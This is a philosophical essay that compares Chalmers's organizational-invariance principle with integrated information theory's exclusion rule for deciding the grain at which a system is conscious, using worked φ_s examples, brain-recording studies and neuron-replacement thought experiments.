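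This changes the result of the two-gate example, and the pair now narrowly beats α. When α is off, it has a 0.9972 chance of staying off, so its differentiation is −log2(0.9972), or about 0.004. Its φ_s can't exceed its differentiation, so it falls from 0.788 to 0.004. The pair has only a 0.9025 chance of staying in its current state, so its differentiation is 0.148 on the effect side and higher on the cause side. Neither value lowers the pair's φ_s, which stays at 0.005. α loses because removing noise, which previously helped it, made it almost deterministic.

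Mayner and colleagues also vary the noise in a general version of the example, where *p* is the chance that a gate turns on when both gates are off, and 1 − *p* is the chance that it stays on when both are on. (This *p* measures noise, unlike the *p* in the table, which measures reliability.) They report that α has more integrated information than the pair only when *p* is above 0.096. Applying their formulas by hand gives a threshold of about 0.056, so the exact value is uncertain. With either threshold, the finer grain has more integrated information at *p* = 0.05.

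The revision also seems to affect the four-gate example. When both macro units are off, they have about a 0.986 chance of both staying off. Their differentiation is therefore about 0.020, less than the 0.044 that each pair of micro units had. At least with the mapping used in *Intrinsic units*, the macro grain no longer has the most integrated information.

*Intrinsic units* and the article by Mayner and colleagues both appeared in final form in April 2026, and Marshall and Tononi are authors of both. *Intrinsic units* still uses the version 4.0 measure, so the two articles reach opposite conclusions about the same two gates. However, *Intrinsic units* includes some noise in its examples to give every system alternative states, and it promises further work on differentiation.

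The revision could also change which time step is best. According to *Intrinsic units*, a single micro unit can't score higher over a longer step, because noise accumulates and makes its next state harder to predict. Under the revised measure, some extra noise can raise the score. A unit with a 0.9 chance of keeping its state scores 0.152 over one update. Over three updates, the chance that it ends in the same state falls to 0.756, and its score rises to about 0.404. The rules for acceptable macro units might exclude this case, but the original reason for excluding it no longer applies.

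The new requirement is easier for large systems to meet. Mayner and colleagues consider *n* units that stay in their current joint state with probability *p* and are otherwise equally likely to go to any other state. Solving their equations shows that the best value of *p* is 1/2 for three units, 1/4 for ten and 1/8 for twenty-seven. A ten-unit system can do best while leaving its current state three times out of four, because each of the 1,023 alternatives is still very unlikely. Coarse-graining, which replaces many noisy units with a few reliable ones, makes the requirement harder to meet.

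Mayner and colleagues point out that differentiation can arise without randomness at the finest grain. Suppose the micro units are deterministic and a macro unit's "off" state covers several micro states, some leading to "off" and others to "on". When the macro unit is off, it then has more than one possible next state. A fully deterministic machine would have a φ_s of zero at its finest grain but might have a higher value at a coarser one.

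This reply relies on averaging over micro states that behave differently, which made the earlier grouping by A alone inaccurate. Here the averaging would provide the alternatives that the system needs to exist for itself. Yet the system is always in one micro state, with only one possible next state. Mayner and colleagues can answer that the micro state doesn't exist from the macro unit's perspective, but this assumes that the macro grain is the right one, which the calculation was supposed to establish.

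### The cost of the search

Neither measure is practical for large systems. A matrix for *n* two-state units has 2^*n* rows, so 300 units would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if we had the matrix, we would need to score every subset of units and try every way of dividing each subset.

Allowing macro units makes the search much longer. Marshall and colleagues applied the 2018 method to a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast, with eight elements representing proteins. There are 4,140 ways to group eight elements. Each grouping had an average of about ten choices of output elements, and they tried three lengths of time step, for a total of 124,176 macro systems. In an average state of the model, only 278 of these had any integrated information. They concluded that a full search was possible only for systems with fewer than ten elements, unless symmetries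 made some of the calculations unnecessary.

That search considered only black boxes with a single output. *Intrinsic units* allows every mapping, and *k* constituents over *t* updates have 2^(2^(*kt*)) − 2 of them. Two gates have 14 mappings over one update and 65,534 over two. Four units over two updates, as in the black-boxing example above, have about 10^77.

We therefore don't know the best grain even for the four-unit and eight-unit examples in *Intrinsic units*. The article shows that one macro system has more integrated information than every micro system, which is enough to rule out the finest grain under version 4.0. It doesn't show whether another macro system has even more.

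*Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) notes that most of a system's possible coarse descriptions are poor accounts of how it works, so we might be able to skip most of them. Building macro units in stages would also shorten the search. Four micro units over one update have 65,534 possible mappings, but if we first combine them into two intermediate units, there are only 14 ways to combine those two. *Intrinsic units* conjectures that many systems will have such a hierarchy, but we would still have to compare the alternatives to choose the right intermediate units.

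Making the grain gradually coarser and stopping when the score falls can also miss the maximum. Marshall and colleagues examined a system of 55 simple gates whose integrated information was 0.453 at the finest grain. It fell to 0.080 when they grouped the gates into 20 elements and rose to 2.333 when they grouped them into five. Many of the groupings in between had no integrated information. Someone who stopped at the first fall would have chosen the finest grain and missed a score about five times as high.

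For a brain, we don't even have the matrix needed to start the search. *Intrinsic units* acknowledges that the search can't rely on full knowledge of a brain's microphysics, and offers the theory's principles as "heuristic guidance" for choosing candidates. Neuroscientists can use approximations to compare a few grains they already have reason to consider, such as neurons and small groups of neurons. This can show which of those grains scores highest, but the exclusion rule requires the highest-scoring of all possible grains.

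## Where do the two rules agree and where do they conflict?

Chalmers's rule gives a sufficient condition for two systems to have the same experience, while integrated information theory's exclusion rule identifies the physical thing that has an experience.

| | Dispositional rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the grain | How the system would respond to possible inputs | The system's power over its own states |
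| Grains that qualify | Every grain that is fine enough | One, unless there is a tie |
| Can the grain change with the system's state? | No | Yes |
| Overlapping minds in one object | Possible | Impossible |
| A system that fails the test | Nothing follows | It is not conscious |

Both rules could be true, because a rule about when two systems have the same experience can be compatible with a theory of what experience is. They conflict only if two systems can share an organization at a grain that fixes their behavior and still have complexes with different structures. Chalmers presents his principle as a law of nature, so such a pair would have to be physically possible, not just conceivable.

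### Where the rules agree

Integrated information theory has its own version of organizational invariance. To score a candidate system, we derive one matrix for its causes and one for its effects. According to *Intrinsic units*, the rest of the calculation doesn't refer to the units' grain, what they are made of or the background around them. If two complexes have the same number of units, the same matrices and the same current state, they have the same Φ-structure and the same experience, even if one is made of neurons and the other of chips. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) accept that a silicon brain could be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's.

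Chalmers's principle has the same implication, provided that a description in terms of those units also determines how the systems behave, which it might not. *Intrinsic units* notes that a change in the timing or rate of a neuron's firing can affect the rest of the brain without switching the state of any unit in the complex, and according to the theory the experience then stays the same. Two people could therefore have matching complexes and behave differently. Chalmers's principle implies nothing about such a pair, because sharing an organization is sufficient but not necessary for having the same experience. So the two rules can't contradict each other about systems with matching complexes.

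### A constructed case of conflict

We can construct a conflict by starting from systems that match in Chalmers's sense. Suppose a plain system has two units, P and Q, each with its own lamp that shines when the unit is on. Each unit has a 0.81 chance of being on at the next step if the other is on now, and a 0.01 chance if the other is off.

A composite system has the same two lamps, but P consists of two gates, A and B, and Q consists of two gates, C and D. P is on when A and B are both on, and Q is on when C and D are both on. Each gate has a 0.9 chance of being on at the next step if both gates in the other pair are on, and 0.1 otherwise. Gates in the same pair have no direct effect on each other.

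The chance that A and B both turn on is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if Q is on, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if Q is off. The same is true of C and D, so both systems have the same matrix for P and Q. That matrix gives the probability of every future pattern of the lamps and includes the interaction between P and Q that produces the pattern. In each system, P and Q occupy separate regions. Chalmers's principle implies that the two systems have the same experience, if they have any, whenever P and Q are in the same states.

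The exclusion rule separates them. These are the φ_s values that the version 4.0 formulas give:

| State | Plain system: P and Q | Composite system: A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off | 1.05 | 0 |
| Everything on | 1.29 | 2.08 |

When all four gates are off, turning on any one of them makes no difference to the others, because each gate responds only when two gates are on together. Cutting all of A's connections to the other gates therefore changes nothing, so the four gates have a φ_s of zero. Every smaller set of gates also has a φ_s of zero. P can't be a macro unit, because its two gates don't form an integrated whole. Albantakis and colleagues write that such a unit would "disintegrate" into its constituents. The composite system therefore contains no complex and has no experience, while the plain system has an experience, however minimal.

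When everything is on, turning off one gate does affect others, and the four gates together have more integrated information than P and Q have in the plain system. P and Q still can't be units of the composite system. Four gates can specify up to 15 distinctions, while two units can specify only three, so the two systems could have very different structures.

The conflict remains under Mayner and colleagues' revised measure. With all units off, the φ_s of P and Q in the plain system falls to about 0.03, while a single macro unit that is on when P and Q differ has a φ_s of about 0.26. The composite system stays at zero because the revision can only lower the φ_s of a given set of units.

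A defender of Chalmers might answer that we are comparing P and Q too coarsely. The two gates inside P help cause its lamp to shine, so under the version of the rule that refers to the causation of behavior, perhaps we should compare the systems gate by gate. They would then have different organizations, and the principle would not apply to them. But we could construct the same conflict with two systems that match gate by gate and differ in what their gates are made of. Only the finest grain avoids this problem, and at that grain the principle would apply to almost no pairs of systems.

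Chalmers discusses a principle that supports the coarser comparison and calls it plausible. Suppose a system implements a simple automaton and a more complex one, each enough to produce its behavior, and the complex automaton itself implements the simple one. On this principle, the system's cognitive properties come from the simple automaton, and the extra structure is an irrelevant implementation detail. Chalmers considers the principle for automata without parts. He thinks we must give up either the principle or those automata, because together they reduce the mind to behavior. Applied to automata with parts, the principle would make the gates in the composite system irrelevant. Proponents of integrated information theory have to reject it, because on their view those details can determine whether there is any experience.

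The lamps behave identically in the two systems, so watching them could not settle the dispute. We would have to look inside the systems to find any difference, and we would need a theory to judge whether it mattered.

The rules can also disagree about how many minds there are. In John Searle's Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese runs a program by hand, following written rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers finds two causal systems in the room, the person's brain and the marks on paper, and expects each to have a mind. *Intrinsic units* allows one complex to serve as background for another, so a conscious person does not automatically prevent the marks from forming a second complex. But the marks affect one another only through the person, who reads several and then writes another. The method doesn't let the background combine the effects of different units, so the marks would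 probably have no integrated information by themselves. If we included the person's brain in the second system, the two candidates would overlap and at most one could be conscious.

### Which behavior, and how close a match?

To apply the dispositional rule, we need to know what counts as an input or an output. If the heat and weak magnetic fields that a brain produces count as outputs, we might need a very fine grain to determine them. Inputs raise the same problem. A description in terms of neurons might determine how a person would answer a question but not how they would respond to a new drug, which acts on molecules. Chalmers requires a system's transitions to be reliable, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances; perhaps not". Restricting the rule to ordinary inputs and bodily movements would give sensible results for people, but we would need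 some reason to think experience depends on the same restriction.

Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and paralyzed but still have minds. He suggests moving the system's boundary inward, so that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex counts as an input, and treating outputs similarly. He also suggests that such a person could have a mind by implementing an automaton that has parts but no inputs or outputs. Both suggestions reasonably explain how a paralyzed person can have a mind, but they make it harder to use behavior to choose a grain. If we can move the boundary as far inward as we like, any neuron's firing can count as an output, and an automaton with no outputs has no behavior on which to base the choice.

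Chalmers's definition of implementation also depends on what a system would do in states it isn't in. The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned in 1989 whether this could matter to experience. Suppose we block a connection in an inactive part of the system. Its current activity stays the same, although it would respond differently to some other input. It seems strange that this could change or remove the system's present experience. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument needs a full treatment. Maudlin's argument gives us no reason to prefer the exclusion rule, though, because φ_s also depends on how a system would behave in other states.

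Chalmers's principle covers only systems with exactly the same organization. If P's chance of turning on were 0.81 in one system and 0.8099 in another, the principle would imply nothing about them. Chalmers points out that noise swamps very small differences, but this doesn't settle how closely two noisy systems must agree. No two brains or machines would ever match perfectly, so to use the principle in practice, we also need to assume that systems with similar organizations have similar experiences.

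### Why should behavior set the grain?

Albantakis and Tononi argue that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. They describe a person who sees a dot on a blank screen and looks straight at it. An artificial system could point a camera at the dot just as well. But the person also experiences an extended space full of locations, which connect with, overlap or include one another. We have no reason to attribute such an experience to the artificial system if nothing inside it could account for one.

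This example does not count against Chalmers, who agrees that two systems can behave alike but differ mentally, and the camera system's internal organization is presumably nothing like a brain's. But he still uses behavior to decide how much of a system's internal organization we must compare, which is odd if experience depends only on the system itself. In the earlier lamp example, giving A and B a lamp each made M too coarse, although nothing inside the pair had changed.

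Chalmers could reply that the extra lamp does not change any experience the pair has, only which other systems we can compare the pair with. This is a good reply when we consider one system, but it causes a problem when we compare two. Suppose two people are having very different experiences, and we disconnect both brains from all their inputs and outputs. Neither brain now has any behavior, so even a description with a single state is fine enough to determine what it will do. Read literally, the rule would imply that the two people now have the same experience. If disconnecting the brains did not change their experiences, they must have had the same experience beforehand, which contradicts our assumption.

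The best way to avoid this result is to count what each brain would do if we reconnected it. That is a natural use of "disposition" and probably restores the level of neurons. But the grain then depends on which body we imagine connecting, and a body with fewer or coarser movements might call for a coarser grain. We could instead require the grain to be fine enough for any body we might connect, but then we are asking about everything the brain could do to anything outside it. This is much closer to describing the brain's internal causal powers than to describing its behavior.

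### Functionalism without the behavioral test

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) develop a position between the two rules. They keep the functionalist idea that systems with the same organization have the same experience, but define that organization by a system's internal mechanisms.

In earlier work, they treated two internal states as the same if the system would produce the same outputs from both, whatever inputs followed. They now consider this definition incomplete, because under it a lookup table with the right outputs would have the same structure as the system it copies. In their new definition, two states are the same only if the internal parts would also behave the same way after every admissible intervention, including interventions on those parts.

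They give an example with two binary variables, x and y, and an input, u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. The output is x. If we build this with two registers, we can set the y register to 1 by hand, and the output will be 1 at the next step. A lookup table could store the right output for every series of inputs, but no part of it would correspond to y, so we could not make the same intervention. The table therefore has the same behavior but a different organization.

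Chalmers's requirement of separate parts already rules out such tables. What Kanai and Ma add is a requirement that the distinctions between states belong to the system itself. If an observer groups a system's physical states into computational states, the grouping must meet five conditions:

- Physical processes inside the system must cause the transitions between groups.
- Interventions must change those transitions in a lawful way.
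- Renaming the variables must leave the structure the same.
- Each group must be defined by its causal role, whatever meaning an observer gives it.
- The present group, together with any input and intervention, must determine the next group.

The last condition excludes groupings like the earlier one by A alone.

Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends on this kind of organization, any two systems that share it have the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Its main use is to make "the same organization" precise, so that someone who thinks a system lacks consciousness has to identify the structure that is missing.

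They also propose that if the organizations of two systems differ by less than some amount ε, their experiences differ by less than *L*ε, where *L* is a constant. This principle would help with the problem of exact matching, but it is an assumption, and applying it would require ways to measure both kinds of difference. It also appears to be incompatible with the exclusion rule. In the composite system with everything off, suppose each gate raises its partner's chance of turning on by 0.01. P and Q would become acceptable macro units, and the highest φ_s under version 4.0 would jump from zero to about 1. An arbitrarily small link would have nearly the same effect, so no constant *L* could be large enough.

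Kanai and Ma reply to Maudlin by counting only components that help produce the system's present state. The y register qualifies because the system reads and rewrites it at every step, but an idle backup mechanism does not. This works well for spare machinery added to a system, but it is less clear how to apply it to a brain, where a neuron that is silent now may still matter because other neurons respond to its silence.

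The two rules differ more in the constructed case. Kanai and Ma work out their definitions only for deterministic systems, but if we extend the last condition to probabilities, the composite system passes all five conditions at two grains. It has the same organization as the plain system at the grain of P and Q, and a different one at the grain of the four gates. Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that a system supports consciousness at more than one grain at once, so the composite system could have the plain system's experience and another one as well. The exclusion rule does not allow this. Kanai and Ma do not claim that exclusion is false, but they recognize that their disagreement with integrated information theory about simulations depends on it.

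Kanai and Ma's approach avoids the objection about lamps, since outputs no longer determine the grain. But on Chalmers's account, behavior also determined when a description was fine enough. Kanai and Ma don't replace that criterion, and they describe the choice of grain as an open problem. They suggest that integrated information, effective information or some other measure of a system's own dynamics might solve it. If they chose the grain with the most integrated information, they would have to accept a version of the exclusion rule. Until they choose a criterion, their framework can establish that two systems match at a particular grain, but not whether experience depends on that grain.

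## What does each rule say about a living brain and about replacing its neurons?

Neither rule names the brain's grain in advance. Each gives a test, and the two tests call for different experiments.

Under the dispositional rule, we would hold a coarse description of the brain fixed, vary the details beneath it and ask whether the person would act differently. If two brain states had the same description in terms of neurons but led to different behavior, that description would be too coarse. Chalmers thinks the neural level is probably fine enough, but he includes more in it than which cells are firing. The artificial neurons in his thought experiments respond to chemical ions as well as electrical signals. He would also include glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, if they turned out to matter. And because dispositions cover what someone would do after learning something new,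 the description needs states for the strengths of the connections between neurons. A component the size of a neuron may therefore need a great many states. If those still left some behavior undetermined, we would need smaller components.

The exclusion rule has a wider range of candidates. Albantakis (2016), in *Macro vs. Micro*, lists molecules, neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain areas, with time steps of 10 milliseconds, 100 milliseconds or a second. She questions what she calls the micro assumption, that all causation happens at the finest level and scientists use coarser levels only for convenience. In her view, we have to calculate which level has the most causal power. It can be a coarser one, because grouping can remove noise or combine powers spread over many parts.

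She points to an experiment proposed by Tononi and other colleagues. Researchers would use optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, to stimulate some neurons many times and record how the others respond. They would then repeat the analysis with groups of neurons treated as single units, to find the scale at which the network makes the most difference to itself. At the time, the theory's measure favored a scale at which responses were more consistent. The revised measure of Mayner and colleagues penalizes a scale at which responses are almost certain, so the same recordings could lead to a different result. A network with very many units would probably avoid this penalty, because its exact next state is never close to certain, but nobody has done the calculation for a brain.

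The exclusion rule also predicts that if the winning units were groups of neurons over intervals of 100 milliseconds, delaying one neuron's signal by a few milliseconds would leave experience the same unless the delay changed a group's state. This would be hard to test, because the delay might change what the person said about their experience without changing the experience. An experimenter who relied on the report would then wrongly conclude that the prediction had failed.

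### From the pace of experience to the length of a time step

Proponents of integrated information theory expect the brain's time steps to be fairly coarse, because an instant of experience seems to last tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Leung and Tsuchiya argue that we can't perceive events that last only microseconds, and that we can tell events apart at a scale of tens of milliseconds but not much less. Over a second or more, we notice several different instants. Leung and Tsuchiya infer that integrated information should be highest between these extremes, at a scale of milliseconds.

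The earlier example of a clock with a fast crystal and a slow display showed one weakness in this inference, and the theory's own account of felt time shows another. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* that the theory attributes the feeling that time flows to neurons connected in a one-way chain. Overlapping stretches of the chain specify directed causes and effects, which are part of the structure that the chain specifies in a single state. How long a moment feels then depends on how the units are connected, so a state that lasted 5 milliseconds could in principle specify an experience that seemed to last 100 milliseconds.

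The pace of experience is better evidence against very long time steps. A complex has one experience per step, so with one-second steps a person's experience could change only once a second. This evidence is not conclusive, because a single experience might contain two flashes in order. The pace is even weaker evidence against very short steps. With one-millisecond steps, each experience might be almost the same as the one before, and the processes behind memory and speech might be too slow to register the difference.

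A simulation by Leung and Tsuchiya suggests that the best time step depends on the delay between cause and effect. They modeled two channels that influenced each other after a delay of ten steps, and integrated information was highest when they analyzed the data at ten steps. If the same is true of brains, the best time step would depend on how long neurons take to influence one another. Signals take only a few milliseconds to travel between connected neurons, which is faster than the pace of experience.

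### Recordings from fruit flies

Leung and Tsuchiya then searched for a peak in recordings from 13 fruit flies, awake and under anesthesia. They used 15 channels across each fly's brain. Each channel recorded a local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons. They counted a channel as "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise. Because the calculation is slow, they treated each pair of channels as a separate system, which gives 105 systems per fly. They used Φ from version 3.0 of the theory.

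They varied the time step in two ways. In the skipping method, they calculated how the state at one moment predicted the state one time step later. In the averaging method, they averaged the voltage over blocks one time step long and calculated how each block predicted the next.

| Method | Φ in awake flies as the time step grows | Ratio of Φ awake to Φ under anesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Falls | Peaks at about 5 milliseconds |
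| Averaging | Rises | Highest at the shortest steps |

Φ itself did not peak at an intermediate time step with either method. The ratio did, but only with skipping, and the peak was shallow. On the fitted curve, the logarithm of the ratio rises from 0.433 at one millisecond to about 0.487 at the peak. The peak's position is also uncertain, since the plotted data seemed to peak between 8 and 16 milliseconds.

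Leung and Tsuchiya used the ratio because Φ followed the same trends under anesthesia, when they assume the flies were not conscious, so those trends might come from the method or from background activity. The ratio is a sensible way to look for a timescale related to being awake, but the exclusion rule selects the timescale with the largest Φ in the awake brain. Suppose Φ falls from 10 to 8 under anesthesia at one time step and from 3 to 1 at another. The second has the higher ratio, but the rule selects the first.

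The missing peak could be due to imperfect data. Leung and Tsuchiya tested two possible problems by varying the delays in their simulation and by leaving one of three channels out of the analysis. Φ was lower than in the original simulation, but it still peaked at about ten steps. Neither problem alone is enough to hide a peak, although a real brain has a much wider range of delays and far more unobserved parts.

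Even the 5-millisecond result doesn't clearly match the pace of a fly's experience, if flies have any. Recordings from flies' eyes suggest that flies can't tell a flickering light from a steady one once it flickers 57 times per second, or about once every 18 milliseconds. Leung and Tsuchiya note that 5 milliseconds is shorter than this but longer than the time signals take to travel between neurons.

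### Has anyone compared grains in a brain?

The fly study compared time steps but not unit sizes, because local field potentials already combine the activity of many neurons. Leung and Tsuchiya believed they were the first to apply the theory directly to neural data to search for a timescale of consciousness. An earlier study of infants' brain waves had compared timescales using a proxy for Φ, but most of the proxy's values were negative, and an amount of integrated information can't be negative.

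Barrett and colleagues go further and say that nobody has calculated the theory's quantities for any real physical system, or investigated how to maximize them over all possible grains. One obstacle is that the theory needs the probability of each next state given only the present one, but at the grains scientists usually use, a brain's next state also depends on its past. The earlier grouping of A and B by A alone had a similar problem. When a description leaves out something that matters, the past can provide clues about it, so the matrix has no single correct entry.

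For this reason, Barrett and colleagues describe the measures used on real brains as proxies for Φ rather than approximations, meaning that they share some features with Φ but have no known limit on how far they can be from its true value. The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than in wakeful rest, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. However, it does not compare the activity of neurons with that of larger groups, and Barrett and colleagues argue that its results also fit other theories of consciousness.

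*Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* studies neural recordings at several scales. It identifies large-scale processes from the data and measures how emergent each one is. The article links changes in consciousness to a reorganization across scales, in which the larger scales still depend partly on the smaller ones. This is useful evidence that no single scale captures everything a brain does. That finding is compatible with the exclusion rule, which requires φ_s to be highest at one scale. The article doesn't test this requirement because it uses a different measure.

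No one has yet shown that φ_s or any proxy favors neurons over molecules or groups of neurons in a living brain. The expectation of a coarse grain comes from small model systems and introspection.

### What the Cogitate experiments tested

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the Cogitate consortium, whose members included Tononi and Chalmers. The experiments tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory, according to which we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance which results would count for or against each theory.

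The experiments had 256 participants. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes separate groups doing the same visual task while researchers recorded their brain activity. One group had functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, another had electrodes inside the skull, and a third had sensors outside the head that detect the brain's magnetic and electrical fields.

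*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later article on how consciousness researchers measure the brain, summarizes the main failed predictions. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the cortex, which the consortium did not find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared. This didn't happen, although the same sites responded strongly when the image appeared. The consortium did not declare either theory refuted.

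These predictions concerned where activity related to consciousness occurs and how long it lasts. Testing them did not require calculating φ_s or comparing neurons with larger or smaller units, so the results can't show which grain is right. They don't test the dispositional rule either, because it makes no prediction about which part of the brain matters.

The missing synchronization counts against the prediction made by integrated information theory's proponents, who had accepted a test at this resolution before they saw the data. The result may still leave the question of grain open, since a defender of the theory could say that the synchronization occurs among units too small for these techniques to detect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, called the available methods "too coarse" for one theory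 to win conclusively.

Animal experiments may be more informative about grain, because researchers can record and control individual neurons more freely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates.

### Fading qualia

Because there is so little evidence from brains, much of the debate depends on thought experiments. Chalmers's two main ones concern qualia, the qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

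He begins by supposing that his principle is false and that a silicon copy of him, called Robot, has the same organization but no experience. We can connect the two by a series of small changes. First, a chip replaces one of his neurons and responds to every input as the neuron would. Then a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, and the two chips communicate directly. This continues until no neurons are left. His organization at the level of neurons never changes, so neither does his behavior.

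His experience has to disappear somewhere in the series. If it disappeared suddenly, swapping a single neuron could turn a whole field of experience on or off. We could even replace that neuron piece by piece until a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers finds this very unlikely because quantities change continuously in the fundamental laws we know of.

If experience instead faded gradually, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about a noise that he hears only as a distant rumble. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out.

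People can be wrong about their experiences, as some blind patients are when they insist that they can see. But Chalmers points out that such patients have impaired reasoning, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice the loss and be unable to say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could support the new belief that his experience is fading, because the remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done. He concludes that experience probably doesn't fade, so Robot is conscious too.

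### Dancing qualia

The first argument leaves open whether Robot has the same experiences as Chalmers. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. A gradual change from red to blue would not make anyone in the series badly wrong about their experience, so Chalmers needs a second argument.

Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference, though it replaces only a tenth of the brain. He imagines installing that stage's silicon circuit in his head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the circuit and the neurons it copies. When he flips the switch, the red apple on his desk looks blue to him, and it looks red again when he flips it back. But his functional organization stays the same, so he doesn't notice the change, however closely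 he watches.

Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's case. He admits some exceptions, such as a very slight change of shade, a change at the unattended edge of vision or a copy that runs at a different speed. He also keeps the replaced part small, because replacing half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He offers both arguments as evidence of what is plausible, not as proof. Running the experiment would not convince a skeptic, since the person would report a constant red whether or not the experience had changed.

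These arguments help explain why Chalmers links the grain to behavior, but they support linking it to how behavior is caused, as one version of his rule does. Suppose we replaced most of Joe's brain with Block's giant lookup table. His reports would continue, but the processes that form his judgments would be gone, so there might be no one left to be mistaken. To get the result Chalmers wants, each replacement must preserve how Joe thinks as well as what he says.

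Chalmers also uses the second argument against a very fine grain. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep working the same way. If experience depended on such details, our qualia might be changing now without our noticing. The exclusion rule largely avoids this problem when the winning units are larger than molecules. A molecular change inside a unit doesn't affect experience if the unit keeps the same state and transition probabilities and still qualifies as a unit.

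### What matters inside the chip

Under the exclusion rule, predicting what happens to experience requires knowing how a chip works, not just that it responds exactly as a neuron does. Suppose neurons are the units of the complex before the replacement.

| Inside the chip | What the chip becomes | Effect on the person's experience |
|---|---|---|
| The parts form an integrated whole | A unit in place of the neuron | None |
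| The parts don't form an integrated whole | Several smaller units, or part of the background | It may shrink, change or split |
| The parts have more φ_s than the person's whole complex | A separate complex | It loses the neuron's contribution |

In the first case, the theory agrees with Chalmers, because the complex keeps the same matrices and current state.

The second case could arise if signals passed through the chip in only one direction. Cutting the return path would then make no difference, so the parts would have a φ_s of zero. Albantakis and colleagues would say that the chip disintegrates into its constituents. This result depends on the recent requirement that the parts of a macro unit form an integrated whole. In 2016, Albantakis required the internal parts of a macro element to contribute to its output but did not require feedback among them. In Marshall and colleagues' example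 with XOR gates and COPY elements, signals apparently traveled in only one direction inside each black box. A one-way chip could therefore count as a unit under the older method but not under the current one.

The third case follows from the ban on overlapping complexes. If the chip's parts have the highest φ_s, they form their own complex, and the person's complex can't include them. Likewise, a person's cortex can form a complex made of neurons only if no living neuron's internal parts have a higher φ_s than the cortex does.

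The two-lamp system from the previous section shows how much the second case can matter. Under version 4.0, P and Q have a φ_s of 1.05 when both are off. If we replace only P with the gates A and B from the composite system, the lamps' behavior doesn't change. But with everything off, A, B and Q together have a φ_s of zero, for the same reason that the four gates did. Every smaller set also has a φ_s of zero, so the replacement has removed the only complex. As before, a slight influence between A and B would bring the value back to about 1.

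This replaces half of a tiny system, so it is not a realistic model of replacing one neuron. In a brain, a single failed chip would probably become part of the background while the remaining neurons continued to form a complex. As more chips failed, the complex would shrink, and it might split in two or give way to a different set of neurons. The person's reports would stay the same because every chip would still send the right signals.

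So with some chips, proponents of the exclusion rule have to accept fading qualia, sudden changes or both. They can offer some explanation for the sudden changes. A rule that always picks the largest of several quantities can switch abruptly from one to another even when each quantity varies smoothly. Chalmers could still object that no other fundamental law works this way.

They can't easily use the reply to Chalmers in Andreas Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, which relies partly on the assumption that consciousness is associated with vagueness. The exclusion axiom has consequences for the brain only if experience has no borderline cases. Someone who accepts the axiom in that sense has to say that Joe definitely has one particular experience and that his reports about it are false.

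### Shanahan's criticism

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, applies the replacement argument to integrated information theory. Replacing neurons with ordinary chips would leave the brain's physical feedback connections in place, which might be enough for consciousness under the theory. He therefore imagines tiny devices that send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, it simulates their connection as well. By the end, the computer simulates the whole brain. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch had argued that such a simulation would not be conscious.

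Shanahan supposes that this happens to Tononi without his knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He could refuse to believe the scan, conclude that he is not conscious, or accept that a simulation can be conscious. Shanahan thinks he would choose the last. Tononi and Koch had written that their own consciousness was the one thing they were absolutely certain of, and Twin Tononi would say the same about his. The original Tononi would have to reply that his twin is wrong.

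In a second story, Tononi becomes Twin Tononi, undergoes torture and then returns to his biological brain. According to the theory, the twin felt nothing, but Tononi now remembers terrible pain. Suppose we offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory before he returns to his biological brain. If he believed the theory, he should accept, because he would expect to feel nothing, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

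He is probably right, but refusing would not show that the theory is false, or even that Tononi doesn't believe it. Someone who was 95 percent confident in the theory could reasonably turn down $10,000 that came with a one in twenty chance of torture.

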